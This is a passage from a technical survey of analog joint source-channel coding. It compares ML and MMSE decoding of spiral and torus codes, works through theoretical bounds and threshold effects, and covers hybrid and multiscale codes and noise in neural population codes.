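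Published gains are broadly in this range. Abou Saleh and colleagues simulated a code that sends a Gaussian source over three channel uses, with a coarsely rounded value in the first and the rounding error on a double spiral in the other two. MMSE decoding gained 2 to 3 dB over ML at SNRs below 10 dB and almost nothing above. For the double spiral alone, with a uniform source, MMSE decoding performed about as well as repetition up to 10 dB and about as well as ML decoding beyond that. So at low SNR, MMSE decoding mostly recovers what the spiral loses relative to a straight line. Khina and colleagues also found that the two decoders perform similarly at moderate and high SNRs.

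Results for dimension reduction come closer to OPTA. Hu, Garcia-Frias and Lamarca (2011), in *Analog Joint Source-Channel Coding Using Non-Linear Curves and MMSE Decoding*, report performance very close to OPTA even at low SNR when several source numbers share one channel use. Fresnedo, Vazquez-Araujo and colleagues (2013), in *Low-Complexity Near-Optimal Decoding for Analog Joint Source Channel Coding Using Space-Filling Curves*, measured MMSE decoding of a 2:1 spiral with a Gaussian source to be within 1.5 dB of OPTA at all SNRs from 0 to 30 dB. These results do not carry over to the 1:2 spiral, because the dimension-reducing codes have no anomalous errors for a decoder to average away.

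Unlike ML decoding, averaging also requires the receiver to know the noise level. If the receiver assumes too little noise, it behaves more like an ML decoder. If it assumes twice the true noise variance, odds of 9 to 1 between 0.2 and 0.8 become 3 to 1, and the reading moves from 0.26 to 0.35. *Improved Decoding of Shannon-Kotel'nikov Mappings* (Rüngeler, Schotsch and Vary, 2010) tests the effect of such misjudgements on the Archimedean spiral and notes that ML decoding minimises the mean squared error only on very good channels. Floor and Ramstad nevertheless assume ML decoding throughout their theory, because the MMSE decoder is hard to analyse for a curved map.

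### Projecting onto a torus before searching

The ML decoder must find the nearest point on a curve that may pass close to the received point many times. Each pass creates a local minimum of the distance, so a downhill search from one guess can end on the wrong fold. For curves that wind around a torus, the decoder can use the torus's circles to shorten the search.

The receiver takes the channel values in pairs and converts each pair to an angle. It discards the distance from the centre of each circle, which the transmitter never varied. The angles together give a point on the unrolled torus, where the receiver can list the candidate stripes directly.

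Take the curve that goes four times around one circle and five times around the other, with equal radii, and let $x$ run from 0 to 1 over the whole loop. The value 0.30 has angles of 0.20 and 0.50 of a turn. Suppose the receiver measures 0.22 and 0.49. The first angle allows four source values: 0.055, 0.305, 0.555 and 0.805. Their second angles would be 0.275, 0.525, 0.775 and 0.025, so 0.305 fits best. With the number of completed turns now known, a least-squares fit to both angles gives

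$$\hat{x} = \frac{4\times1.22 + 5\times1.49}{4^2+5^2} = 0.3007 .$$

The shortcut only approximates ML decoding. In the formula that Buvarp and colleagues derive, the ML decoder weights the evidence from each circle by the received distance from that circle's centre. A pair that arrives near the centre has a very unreliable angle and should count for little, but the projection resets every distance to the circle's radius. This makes little difference when noise is weak, because the received distances are already close to the radii, but strong noise can make the projection select a different fold than ML decoding would.

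### What each decoder costs

The integral in the MMSE formula usually has no closed form, so the receiver replaces it with a sum over a grid of source values. Fresnedo and colleagues describe how much computation this can take in dimension reduction. With $N$ source numbers per channel use and $L$ grid values for each, the sum has $L^N$ terms, and spreading a 2:1 code over four antennas raises this to $L^8$. ML decoding needs only a few operations, because the single received value already gives the position on the curve. Fresnedo and colleagues therefore propose a compromise that multiplies the received value by $\mathrm{SNR}/(1+\mathrm{SNR})$ and then applies ML decoding. In their simulations, this performed about as well as MMSE decoding and beat plain ML decoding below 15 dB.

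In bandwidth expansion there is only one unknown number, so the grid has $L$ points regardless of the number of channel uses. The spiral in the worked example is about $160\sigma$ long at $\sigma = 0.05$, and four grid points per $\sigma$ are ample, which gives 640 points. An exhaustive ML search over the same grid would take nearly as much work. The shrink-first compromise is also less useful, since the decoder must still pick a single fold after shrinking the received point.

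Abou Saleh and colleagues avoid the sum by dividing the channel plane into small cells and storing the decoded value for each. With 100 cells per axis, the table has 10,000 entries for two channel uses but 100 million for four, and it has to be recomputed when the noise level changes.

### A neural network that appears to beat the optimum

Buvarp and colleagues trained neural networks to decode their tube codes and state that, at low SNR, the networks outperform both the ML and the MMSE decoder for every number of channel uses. The first half of the claim is plausible. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to approximate the average, which beats ML decoding when the noise is strong. With 100 channel uses at an SNR of $-10$ dB, they report a gain of nearly 8 dB. (Their comparison decoder, labelled MAP for "maximum a posteriori", picks the most probable value, which for a uniform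 source is the ML choice.)

The second half cannot be true of the exact MMSE decoder. The comparison is in SDR, so a different measure of error does not explain it. The explanation is probably the formula they label MMSE, which averages the channel coordinates instead of the source value and treats each coordinate separately, with its own prior. The formula therefore ignores that all the coordinates depend on the same $x$, and this shared dependence is what protects the code against noise. Even a correct average of the whole channel vector would not be enough, because the average of two points on different folds lies between the folds, and finding the nearest curve point to it still means choosing a fold. The printed prior also has a plus sign where the density of a sine or cosine has a minus, though this may be only a misprint.

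Other results in the same paper support this reading. The decoder labelled MMSE performs about as well as the MAP decoder, whereas an exact MMSE decoder should be clearly better at low SNR. In a separate comparison with two channel uses, the Archimedean spiral with MMSE decoding performs better than the neural decoder at every SNR, while the same spiral with ML decoding performs worse than it below 9 dB. This is weaker evidence about the decoders because the codes also differ, as the tube code with two channel uses is just an arc of a circle.

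The networks were also far from optimal. With 100 channel uses at $-5$ dB, adding the projected points and the angles to the network's input raised the SDR by 11 dB, to 13 dB. The receiver computes both from the raw channel values, so adding them would not improve an exact decoder.

The network also requires a lot of computation, about 1.3 million multiplications per reading. Buvarp and colleagues estimate that torus decoding takes 2,600 times less work, though their formulas omit constant factors. For their code with eight channel uses at 10 dB, computing the exact average needs a grid of about 520 points, which takes about 4,200 multiplications and 520 exponentials. The network performs roughly 300 times as many multiplications.

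### A coarse second reading

Averaging limits the error when the decoder doesn't know the fold, but a second source of information can identify it. Suppose the transmitter sends 0.64 on the worked spiral and noise moves the received point to the midline between 0.64 and 0.16. The ML decoder has to guess between them, and the MMSE decoder returns 0.40. Now suppose the receiver also has an independent measurement of $x$, with a typical error of 0.1, that reads 0.55. This makes 0.64 about 1,300 times as likely as 0.16, and the MMSE decoder returns 0.6396. The measurement can be coarse because it only has to identify the fold, and the position along the fold then gives the precise value.

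More generally, let the coarse reading have a Gaussian error with standard deviation $\tau$, and let two folds a distance $\Delta$ apart represent source values that differ by $J$. The coarse reading acts as an extra coordinate that lifts the folds away from each other, and the probability of a jump becomes

$$Q\!\left(\tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{\Delta^2}{\sigma^2}+\frac{J^2}{\tau^2}}\right).$$

Averaging over the source for the $\Delta = 0.4$ spiral at $\sigma = 0.1$, where it had fallen below repetition, gives:

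| Typical error of the coarse reading | Coarse reading alone | Repetition plus coarse reading | Spiral plus coarse reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| no reading | 0 dB | 17.1 dB | 11.4 dB |
| 0.10 | 9.7 dB | 17.7 dB | 22.3 dB |
| 0.05 | 15.4 dB | 19.3 dB | 27.0 dB |

The last figure is almost exactly what the spiral would achieve without jumps. Repetition gains little from the coarse reading because it has no folds that the decoder could mistake for one another. A third channel use of the same power, carrying $x$ unchanged, would give a coarse reading with a typical error of 0.058, so no separate instrument is needed.

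In Abou Saleh and colleagues' code with three channel uses, the spiral carries only the rounding error. The coarse value therefore does not help the receiver choose between the spiral's arms, and the spiral cannot correct a mistake in the coarse value. The code still beat the three-use version of Kleiner and Rimoldi's repeated-rounding scheme by 3 to 5 dB.

Side information helps only if it distinguishes the source values on neighbouring folds. *Multi-periodic neural coding for adaptive information transfer* (Yoo, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2015) compares two codes of nearly equal length whose segments are about 0.20 apart in a unit square. One sends the fractional parts of $x$ and $5x$, the other those of $3x$ and $4x$. If the receiver learns that $x$ lies between 0.5 and 0.75, two segments remain possible in each code. In the first code they are neighbours, still 0.20 apart, so the information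 does not prevent jumps between them. In the second they are 0.80 apart, so the code tolerates noise of four times the amplitude, or 12 dB more.

The difference comes from the order of the segments. A jump to a neighbouring segment changes $x$ by about 0.19 in the first code and by at least 0.28 in the second, so only in the second does the jump always land outside an interval 0.25 wide. The transmitter does not need to know what extra information the receiver has, or whether it has any. On the double spiral, where neighbouring arms carry opposite signs, knowing the sign of $x$ doubles the distance to the nearest possible arm, which allows 6 dB more noise.

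## One code for an unknown noise level

The spiral in the worked example suits an SNR near 20 dB, where its folds are $8\sigma$ apart. But a transmitter often cannot know the SNR, because a radio link fades or because one broadcast reaches many receivers at different distances. It then has to use the same curve at every noise level.

If the noise is weaker than expected, the fixed length of the curve limits the gain. The spiral's SDR is then about $20.6\cdot\mathrm{SNR}$, so it rises by one decibel per decibel of SNR, while OPTA rises by two. At an SNR of 40 dB, the fixed spiral reaches an SDR of 53.1 dB, and a spiral rebuilt for that noise level would reach 70.3 dB.

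A digital code gains even less. Suppose the transmitter rounds the source number to one of 25 evenly spaced values and sends the two base-5 digits of that value's index, one per channel use. The rounding error remains even if the noise vanishes, so the SDR cannot exceed $25^2 = 625$, or 28.0 dB.

| SNR | Repetition | Fixed spiral, $\Delta = 0.4$ | Fixed digital code, 25 values | OPTA, uniform source |
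|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 dB | 17.1 dB | 11.4 dB | 14.9 dB | 29.8 dB |
| 20 dB | 23.0 dB | 32.3 dB | 27.5 dB | 41.6 dB |
| 30 dB | 33.0 dB | 43.1 dB | 28.0 dB | 61.5 dB |
| 40 dB | 43.0 dB | 53.1 dB | 28.0 dB | 81.5 dB |

*Robust Joint Source-Channel Coding for Delay-Limited Applications* (Taherzadeh and Khandani, 2008) calls the curve's slope of 1 a "mild saturation effect", in contrast to the complete saturation of digital codes. Both kinds of code also have a threshold at low signal-to-noise ratios, below which anomalous errors dominate.

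### Ziv's limit on smooth maps

The slope of 1 is not peculiar to spirals. Ziv (1970), in *The behavior of analog communication systems*, derived lower bounds on the error from the smoothness of the map. In the form that Taherzadeh and Khandani restate, the condition concerns how far the channel point moves, on average, when the source value shifts by a small amount $h$. If there are constants $A$ and $\gamma$ such that

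$$E\,\|\mathbf{s}(x+h)-\mathbf{s}(x)\|^2 \le A\,h^{\gamma}$$

for all sufficiently small $h$, then the mean squared error is at least a constant times $\sigma^{4/\gamma}$.

The proof applies Ziv's two-point argument, which Kleiner and Rimoldi also used, to the source values $x$ and $x+h$. For a uniform source, averaging over $x$ gives, apart from a small correction at the ends of the interval,

$$D \;\ge\; \frac{h^2}{4}\,Q\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{A h^\gamma}}{2\sigma}\right).$$

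This holds for every small $h$, so we can choose the one that makes the argument of $Q$ equal to 1. Then $h^2 = (4\sigma^2/A)^{2/\gamma}$, which is proportional to $\sigma^{4/\gamma}$. (Taherzadeh and Khandani print the exponent as $2/\gamma$. A straight line has $\gamma = 2$ and an error proportional to $\sigma^2$, so $4/\gamma$ must be the right one.)

A curve with bounded speed also has $\gamma = 2$, so its SDR can grow at most in proportion to the SNR. If the curve has a finite number of breaks, a shift of $h$ crosses a break for a fraction of source values proportional to $h$, so $\gamma = 1$ and the theorem permits an error as small as $\sigma^4$. This agrees with Ziv's summary, in which the error of any "practical" scheme falls no faster than the inverse square of the signal power. But if the code consists of finitely many smooth pieces, applying the argument within each piece gives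 a limit of $\sigma^2$ again.

Ziv concludes that no single scheme of this kind can reach the ideal error at all powers if the channel's bandwidth exceeds the source rate. A band of width $W$ carries $2W$ values per second, so his condition means more than two channel uses per source number. For a smooth curve, the same conclusion holds even with two uses per source number.

The theorem does not rule out using a different code for each noise level, or a map too rough to satisfy the condition with a large $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 2/N$, the bound is $\sigma^{2N}$, which has the same slope as OPTA. Curves that fill the whole channel space can be this rough, but Taherzadeh and Khandani report that self-similar curves of this kind scale no better than linear codes, because jumps to adjacent parts of the curve dominate the error.

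### The price of being optimal at one noise level

Long blocks do not remove the conflict either. In *Distortion Bounds for Broadcasting with Bandwidth Expansion*, Reznic, Feder and Zamir (2006) bounded the distortion when a transmitter sends one Gaussian source to two receivers with different noise levels. A code for an unknown noise level faces the same problem, since one transmitted signal has to work at both levels. In *Ozarow-Type Outer Bounds for Memoryless Sources and Channels*, Kochman, Ordentlich and Polyanskiy give a shorter derivation of the 2006 bound and extend it to other sources and channels.

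Let $\mathrm{SNR}_0$ belong to the noisier receiver and $\mathrm{SNR}_1$ to the better one. If the code is exactly optimal for the noisier receiver, so that $\mathrm{SDR}_0 = (1+\mathrm{SNR}_0)^N$, the bound reduces to

$$\mathrm{SDR}_1 - 1 \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{SNR}_1}{\mathrm{SNR}_0}\,(\mathrm{SDR}_0 - 1).$$

With two channel uses per source number, a code that reaches OPTA at an SNR of 20 dB can achieve at most 50.1 dB at an SNR of 30 dB, where OPTA is 60.0 dB. With $N=1$ the bound equals OPTA, since uncoded transmission is optimal at every SNR.

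The derivation compares the source with a blurred copy of it, made by adding artificial Gaussian noise. Each receiver's information splits into information about the blurred copy and information about finer detail. To give the better receiver $t$ nats of detail per channel use (a nat is 1.44 bits), the transmitter has to vary its signal in ways that do not depend on the blurred copy. For the noisier receiver, this variation acts as extra noise. If the noise variances are $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_0^2$, that receiver can learn at most

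$$\frac12\ln\frac{P+\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_1^2e^{2t}+\sigma_0^2-\sigma_1^2}$$

nats per channel use about the blurred copy. The general inequality holds for any amount of blur, and letting the blur shrink to zero gives the simple form above.

The restriction is much weaker if the code does not have to reach OPTA exactly at the noisier receiver. At high SNR with $N=2$, suppose that the code falls short of OPTA by a factor $\kappa$ at that receiver. The general inequality then allows the much better receiver up to a fraction $(\kappa-1)/\kappa$ of its own OPTA. A code that is 1 dB short at the noisier receiver could be as little as 6.9 dB short at the better one, and a code that is 3 dB short at the noisier receiver could be 3 dB short at both. The inequality does not show that such codes exist, and Kochman and colleagues describe the best trade-off as an open problem.

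*Comments on "Approximate Characterizations for the Gaussian Source Broadcast Distortion Region"* (2016) examines a related bound for any number of receivers. The bound is strictly tighter than applying OPTA to each receiver separately when there is bandwidth expansion and at least two receivers, but it is no tighter under bandwidth compression.

*Joint Wyner-Ziv/Dirty Paper coding by modulo-lattice modulation* (2008) gives a single long-block code that can work well over a wide range of high SNRs when the source and channel have equal dimensions. It applies even if the receiver has side information and the transmitter knows some of the interference. The code's SDR can approach at least $(\mathrm{SNR}_0-1)/(\mathrm{SNR}_0+1)$ times the optimum at every SNR above $\mathrm{SNR}_0$. For $\mathrm{SNR}_0 = 100$, the loss is less than 0.1 dB.

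### Why long codes break down abruptly

Below its threshold, the spiral's SDR falls steeply, but the fall is spread over several decibels. In long codes, the breakdown can occur at almost a single noise level. *Threshold Effects in Parameter Estimation as Phase Transitions in Statistical Mechanics* (Merhav, 2010) explains the difference using a code that represents a number by the delay of a short pulse.

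The transmitter has a window of duration $T$ and average power $P$, so the pulse has energy $PT$. The channel adds white noise of spectral density $N_0/2$. The receiver slides a copy of the pulse along the received signal and picks the position with the highest correlation. A narrower pulse allows a finer reading but needs more bandwidth. If its width shrinks as $e^{-RT}$, the window contains about $e^{RT}$ separate positions, and $R$ is the exponential rate at which the bandwidth grows with $T$.

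At the correct position the correlation is about $PT$. At a wrong position it is pure noise, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sqrt{N_0PT/2}$. A single wrong position rarely wins, but there are exponentially many of them. The largest of $e^{RT}$ Gaussian values is about $\sqrt{2RT}$ standard deviations, or $T\sqrt{N_0PR}$. It exceeds $PT$ when

$$R > C = \frac{P}{N_0},$$

where $C$ is the capacity of the channel with unlimited bandwidth, in nats per second.

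Both competing correlations grow in proportion to $T$, but the random variation in the correct one grows only as $\sqrt T$, so the transition becomes sharper as the code gets longer. With 1,000 separate positions, raising the noise from 1 dB below the critical level to 1 dB above it increases the probability of choosing a wrong position from about a fifth to about a half. A code a hundred times as long at the same $R$ has $10^{300}$ positions, and the same change in the noise increases that probability from about two in a million to more than 99.99%.

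For well-designed pulse or frequency codes, the probability of an anomalous error below capacity falls as $e^{-TE(R)}$, with

$$E(R) = \begin{cases} C/2 - R, & R < C/4,\\ (\sqrt C-\sqrt R)^2, & C/4 \le R < C. \end{cases}$$

The weak-noise error falls as $e^{-2RT}$. The error from anomalies falls at the same rate when $R = C/6$, where the total error falls as $e^{-CT/3}$, the fastest rate these codes can achieve. At a larger $R$, anomalous errors dominate the total although they are still rare. Once $R$ exceeds $C$, the total error no longer falls with $T$.

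The physical analogy is the random energy model, which Bernard Derrida introduced in the early 1980s as a simplified model of disordered magnets. Its states have random energies, just as the wrong pulse positions have random correlations. The posterior distribution of the delay has one sharp peak at the true value for $R<C$, which corresponds to an ordered phase, and exponentially many spikes scattered over the whole range above $C$. If the bandwidth stays fixed, the number of positions grows only in proportion to $T$, and no phase transition occurs.

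A linearly encoded quantity can acquire a threshold from a nonlinearly encoded one. Merhav finds that if the amplitude of the pulse is also unknown, errors in the delay cause anomalous errors in the amplitude, even though the amplitude on its own has no threshold. Averaging over candidates does not always smooth out a transition. *Statistical Physics of Signal Estimation in Gaussian Noise* (Merhav, Guo and Shamai, 2008) gives examples in which the minimum mean squared error itself jumps as the noise changes.

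### Trading accuracy for fewer anomalous errors

Total mean squared error combines small and large errors. Merhav (2018), in *Trade-offs Between Weak-Noise Estimation Performance and Outage Exponents in Nonlinear Modulation*, separates them for a code that sends one number in $n$ channel uses. An outage occurs when the noise causes an anomalous error, and the designer may decide which noise vectors count as outages. Merhav requires the probability of an outage to be at most $e^{-\lambda n}$, where the constant $\lambda$ is the outage exponent, and asks how small the error can be when no outage occurs.

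Let $w$ be the positive solution of $w-\ln(1+w) = 2\lambda$. Merhav's bound for squared error, at high SNR and up to factors that grow or shrink more slowly than exponentially in $n$, is

$$D_{\text{no outage}} \;\gtrsim\; \left(\frac{1+w}{\mathrm{SNR}}\right)^{n}.$$

To meet the outage constraint, the tube around the curve must have a radius of about $\sigma\sqrt{n(1+w)}$, compared with a typical noise length of $\sigma\sqrt n$. The volume argument then bounds the length of the curve. Unlike the usual weak-noise calculation, this bound applies to any decoder and doesn't require the curve to be differentiable.

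For $\lambda = 0.1$, the factor $1+w$ is 1.77, or 2.5 dB. With 100 channel uses, the probability of an outage is at most $e^{-10}$, about 1 in 22,000, and the SDR falls by 2.5 dB per channel use. This margin also protects against underestimating the noise, because a typical noise vector stays in the tube until the noise is about 2.5 dB stronger than estimated.

Merhav shows that a digital code meets the bound when $\lambda$ is at most about 0.153. The transmitter rounds the number and sends the index of the rounded value as a point of a lattice whose cells are nearly spherical. But this result assumes a known noise level. If the noise is weaker than expected, the code's rounding error stays the same.

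### Sending the leftover as well

Like Kleiner and Rimoldi's scheme, a hybrid digital-analog code transmits both the rounded value and the rounding error. In a 1:2 example with the same power as the spiral, the transmitter divides $[0,1]$ into five equal intervals. In the first channel use, it sends the index of the interval containing $x$ as one of five evenly spaced values. In the second, it sends the rounding error, which is $x$ minus the interval's centre, scaled up to use the full power. If $x = 0.64$, the interval is $[0.6, 0.8]$, its centre is 0.7, and the rounding error is $-0.06$.

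With $P = 1/4$ per channel use, the five values are 0.354 apart and the leftover is magnified 8.66 times. The receiver picks the nearest of the five values, divides the second reading by 8.66, and adds the two parts. At $\sigma = 0.05$, the weak-noise error is $0.0025/75 = 3.3\times10^{-5}$. The probability of a jump to a given neighbouring value is $Q(3.54)$, about $2.0\times10^{-4}$. Averaged over the five values, each has 1.6 neighbours, and a jump changes $x$ by 0.2, so the anomalous error is

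$$1.6 \times 2.0\times10^{-4}\times 0.04 = 1.3\times10^{-5}.$$

The SDR is 32.5 dB, almost the same as the spiral's.

In the channel plane, this code is five parallel segments. Their total length is 8.66, slightly more than the spiral's, and they are slightly closer together than the spiral's arms. As $x$ increases, the channel point runs along one segment and then jumps to the start of the next. Floor and Ramstad allow piecewise continuous maps in their definition so that it covers such codes. Reversing every second segment to form a continuous zigzag would raise the mean squared jump by a third.

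The hybrid code's threshold is milder than the spiral's because a jump always changes $x$ by 0.2, whereas a jump between the spiral's turns can change it by up to 0.64. At 14 dB the hybrid code has an SDR of 15.1 dB, against 11.4 dB for the spiral. Using four intervals instead of five lowers the hybrid code's SDR at 20 dB by only half a decibel, to 32.0 dB, but raises it at 14 dB to 17.8 dB, slightly better than repetition.

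When the noise is weak, a hybrid code with $K$ intervals has an SDR of $K^2\cdot\mathrm{SNR}$. At an SNR of 40 dB, the five-interval code reaches 54.0 dB, while the digital code with 25 values is still at 28.0 dB. But the slope is again 1, as it must be for a finite number of smooth segments.

Long blocks can make the digital part ideal. Suppose that half of the channel uses carry a digital description designed for $\mathrm{SNR}_0$ and the other half carry the leftover uncoded. At any SNR above $\mathrm{SNR}_0$, the best possible result is

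$$\mathrm{SDR} = (1+\mathrm{SNR}_0)(1+\mathrm{SNR}).$$

This code reaches OPTA at the design SNR. If the design SNR is 20 dB and the actual SNR is 30 dB, it falls only 0.04 dB short of the broadcast bound. Other codes that are optimal at the design SNR can therefore do almost no better at higher SNRs.

Hybrid codes with short blocks cannot follow OPTA so closely. Taherzadeh and Khandani prove that every such code for a single source number has at least the logarithmic loss of Kleiner and Rimoldi's scheme if the receiver decodes the two parts separately. This holds even when the designer chooses the number of intervals for each noise level.

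### Maps with detail at every scale

A single code can gain more than 1 dB per decibel over an unlimited range only if it contains detail that becomes useful as the noise falls. Taherzadeh and Khandani build such codes from the binary digits of the source number. Their simplest scheme assigns the digits to the $N$ channel uses in turn, then reads each string as a fraction in a base $\alpha$ greater than 2. With two channel uses, the binary digits 1011 become the strings 11 and 01. In base 4 these represent $\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16} = 0.3125$ and $\tfrac1{16} = 0.0625$.

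Because the digits are only 0 or 1, the larger base leaves gaps. In base 4, a string that starts with 0 represents at most 0.083 and a string that starts with 1 represents at least 0.25. Smaller gaps of the same proportions protect the later digits. Each time the noise amplitude falls by a factor of $\alpha$, the receiver can read one more digit in every channel use. This gives an SDR slope of

$$\beta = N\,\frac{\log 2}{\log\alpha},$$

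apart from logarithmic factors. With four channel uses the slope is 2 in base 4 and 2.52 in base 3. As $\alpha$ approaches 2 the slope approaches $N$, but the gaps close and the code performs worse under strong noise.

The gaps waste part of the channel space. Box-counting dimension, a standard measure of how fully a set occupies space, describes how fast the number of boxes of side $\epsilon$ needed to cover the set grows as $\epsilon$ shrinks. Taherzadeh and Khandani prove that the SDR slope of any map is at most the box-counting dimension of its transmitted points. With boxes of side $\sigma$, noise can easily move a point anywhere within its box. If $m$ boxes cover the set, the receiver can reliably distinguish only about $m$ source intervals, so the mean squared error is at least of order $1/m^2$. A smooth curve of finite length has dimension 1, which gives the slope of 1 again.

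Their second scheme reaches the full slope $N$ with one map. It sends the binary digits in groups of increasing length and puts a zero after each group as a guard. With two channel uses, the first carries $b_1\,0\,b_4b_5b_6\,0\dots$ and the second carries $b_2b_3\,0\,b_7b_8b_9b_{10}\,0\dots$, both in ordinary base 2. The guard zeros keep small noise from changing earlier groups, and they take up a shrinking share of the digits as the groups get longer. The error is at most

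$$D \le c_1\,\sigma^{2N}\,2^{\,c_2\sqrt{-\log_2\sigma}} .$$

The last factor grows more slowly than any power of $1/\sigma$, so the slope tends to $N$, but the gap to OPTA in decibels may still grow without limit. In a simulation with four channel uses, the slope was close to 4 overall, though uneven. At SNRs of 40 to 50 dB, for example, most of the distortion came from errors in the second group of digits in the first channel use.

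### Keeping the gap bounded

Taherzadeh and Khandani also describe a family of maps, one for each halving of the noise amplitude, whose gap to OPTA stays below a fixed number of decibels. These maps give the leading digits wider safety margins than the later ones. If the noise amplitude is about $2^{-k}$ and each channel use carries $k$ binary digits, the last digit gets a margin of one noise unit, the one before it two, and so on up to $k$ for the first. Errors in earlier digits cause more distortion, but their probability falls faster than the distortion grows.

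The printed formula does not provide these margins. With $k=5$, it gives the digit strings 10000 and 01110 the same channel value, so two distant source values can have the same channel point even without noise. The design is easy to repair. If each digit's weight exceeds the sum of all later weights by the required margin, the margins are correct, and the total range stays bounded because

$$\sum_{j=1}^{\infty} j\,2^{-j} = 2 .$$

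The rest of the proof then holds. The logarithmic loss thus comes from giving all digits equal protection and is not inherent to sending one number at a time, a question that Kleiner and Rimoldi's later paper left open. However, the constant in the proof exceeds $2^{35}$ for $N=2$, which allows a gap of over 100 dB. The result concerns the limit of very weak noise and does not show that the code would beat a spiral at 20 dB.

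A variant of the family uses the guarded groups for the remaining digits. Each map then has a bounded gap at its design noise level and a slope that tends to $N$ when the noise is weaker than that. The broadcast bound allows this because none of these maps is exactly optimal at its design level.

In *Universal Joint Source-Channel Coding Under an Input Energy Constraint*, Lev and Khina (2021) consider a transmitter that has unlimited bandwidth but limited energy and does not know the noise level. If the energy per source number is $\mathcal{E}$ and the transmitter spreads it over more and more channel uses, OPTA tends to $e^{\mathcal{E}/\sigma^2}$. Their code has several layers that share this energy, so each extra layer leaves less for the others. In each layer, a modulo operation removes the large-scale part of a value, much as the shift map drops leading digits. Some layers send the result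 linearly and others as the position of a pulse. The linear layers have no threshold of their own, while the pulse layers are more accurate once the noise is weak enough.

For one uniform source number, *Few-Shot Channel-Agnostic Analog Coding* (2024) proves that the best SDR satisfies

$$N\log\mathrm{SNR} - 10N\log\log\mathrm{SNR} + o(\log\log\mathrm{SNR}) \;\le\; \log\mathrm{SDR}^* .$$

The loss is at most a power of $\log\mathrm{SNR}$, which eventually grows more slowly than the factor $2^{c_2\sqrt{-\log_2\sigma}}$ in the bound for guarded groups. But the guarantee is not useful at practical SNRs, because for any $N$, the two leading terms guarantee an SDR above 1 only when the SNR exceeds about 155 dB.

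## Local and global errors in neural population codes

Populations of neurons also represent continuous quantities, such as an animal's position along a track, as lists of noisy numbers. Each neuron has a tuning curve, which gives its mean firing rate (in electrical pulses, or spikes, per second) at each value of the quantity. The mean rates of $N$ neurons are the coordinates of a point in $N$ dimensions, and the point traces a curve as the quantity varies. Each neuron corresponds to a channel use, and the variation in its firing from trial to trial is the noise.

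*Random Compressed Coding with Neurons* (Blanco Malerba, Pieropan and colleagues, 2022) uses two populations of three neurons each to illustrate how tuning shapes this curve. In one, each neuron responds to a single broad range of stimuli, and the curve is one loop that keeps distant stimuli apart. In the other, the neurons respond periodically, with three different periods, and the curve winds through much more of the available space. The longer curve reduces weak-noise errors, which neuroscientists call "local", but can cause anomalous errors, which they call "global" or "catastrophic".

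### Curves made by random connections

Some neurons, such as the grid cells involved in navigation, do have periodic responses, firing at regularly spaced positions. Blanco Malerba and colleagues asked whether an accurate code needs this regularity or whether random responses are enough.

Their model has two layers. The first has 500 sensory neurons with preferred stimuli evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and each neuron's response falls off around its preferred stimulus as a Gaussian of width $w$. These neurons feed a smaller layer of $N$ neurons through random connections, which give each second-layer neuron an irregular tuning curve made of many overlapping bumps. Each second-layer neuron also has independent Gaussian noise. The SNR is the variance of a neuron's mean response across stimuli, divided by the noise variance. The model holds the response variance fixed when $w$ changes, much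 as a power limit would.

If $w$ is extremely small, the curve breaks up into unrelated random points, one for each preferred stimulus. This is Shannon's random choice of signal points, with each neuron supplying one coordinate. Any mistake is then likely to be large, but mistakes become exponentially rarer as the number of neurons grows. With 500 stimuli and an SNR of 2, their formula gives an error rate of about one in 900 trials for 30 neurons and one in 33,000 for 40. If the number of stimuli doubles, two more neurons are enough to keep the error rate the same.

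A larger $w$ joins the points into a smooth curve. For a uniform stimulus, the mean squared error is then approximately

$$D \approx \frac{2w^2}{N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}} \;+\; \frac{1}{6\,w\sqrt{2\pi N}}\left(1+\frac{\mathrm{SNR}}{2}\right)^{-N/2}.$$

The first term is the local error. Narrower sensory tuning makes the responses change faster with the stimulus, so the curve's speed is proportional to $1/w$. The second term is the global error. The curve has about $1/w$ segments in unrelated positions, and noise can shift the reading to any of them. The last factor is the exponential part of the probability of a jump to one specific segment, averaged over the random distances between segments. The factor $1/6$ is the mean squared difference between two random stimuli.

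For 30 neurons at an SNR of 2, the formula gives these root-mean-square errors:

| Sensory tuning width $w$ | Local error alone | Total error | Share of squared error from global errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0009 | 0.0087 | 99% |
| 0.010 | 0.0018 | 0.0064 | 92% |
| 0.018 | 0.0033 | 0.0056 | 66% |
| 0.030 | 0.0055 | 0.0065 | 29% |
| 0.060 | 0.0110 | 0.0112 | 5% |

The best width is about 0.018. Setting the derivative of the formula to zero shows that, at the best width, global errors always contribute twice as much to the mean squared error as local errors. Global errors are still rare, occurring about once in 8,000 trials in this example. Thirty neurons with straight-line tuning, which is equivalent to repetition, would have an error of 0.037.

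With more neurons, the curve can be more irregular. The best width falls from 0.053 for 20 neurons to 0.006 for 40, and the total error falls from 0.020 to 0.0016. This exponential improvement stops at about 50 neurons, when the best width reaches the spacing of the sensory neurons. If the width stays fixed, the error falls exponentially only until global errors become negligible, and the mean squared error then falls as $1/N$. At $w = 0.03$, the switch to this slower decline occurs at about 27 neurons.

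At the best width, the mean squared error falls roughly as $(1+\mathrm{SNR}/2)^{-N/3}$. At an SNR of 2, each extra neuron therefore adds about 1 dB of SDR but raises OPTA by 4.8 dB. For weak signals, the exponent matches the fastest rate that Merhav found for pulse codes, so random connections do surprisingly well. The formula averages over all random networks, including those whose curves pass unusually close to themselves, so a selected network could do better.

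The formula agreed closely with simulations of the same model. However, the condition Blanco Malerba and colleagues give for using the tangent approximation compares the noise variance with $w^2$. These have different units, and their own simulations would fail the condition. Replacing the noise variance with the squared local error gives $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR} \gg 3/4$, which 30 neurons at an SNR of 2 easily meet.

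Independent noise is a strong assumption for neurons that share inputs. When the sensory neurons are noisy too, the connections spread their noise to many neurons in the second layer, making the noise there correlated. These correlations mainly affect local errors, and only slightly if the second layer is much smaller than the first. If sensory noise makes up a tenth of the total and the second layer has a tenth as many neurons as the first, the correlations raise the local squared error by about 1%.

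### Recordings from monkey motor cortex

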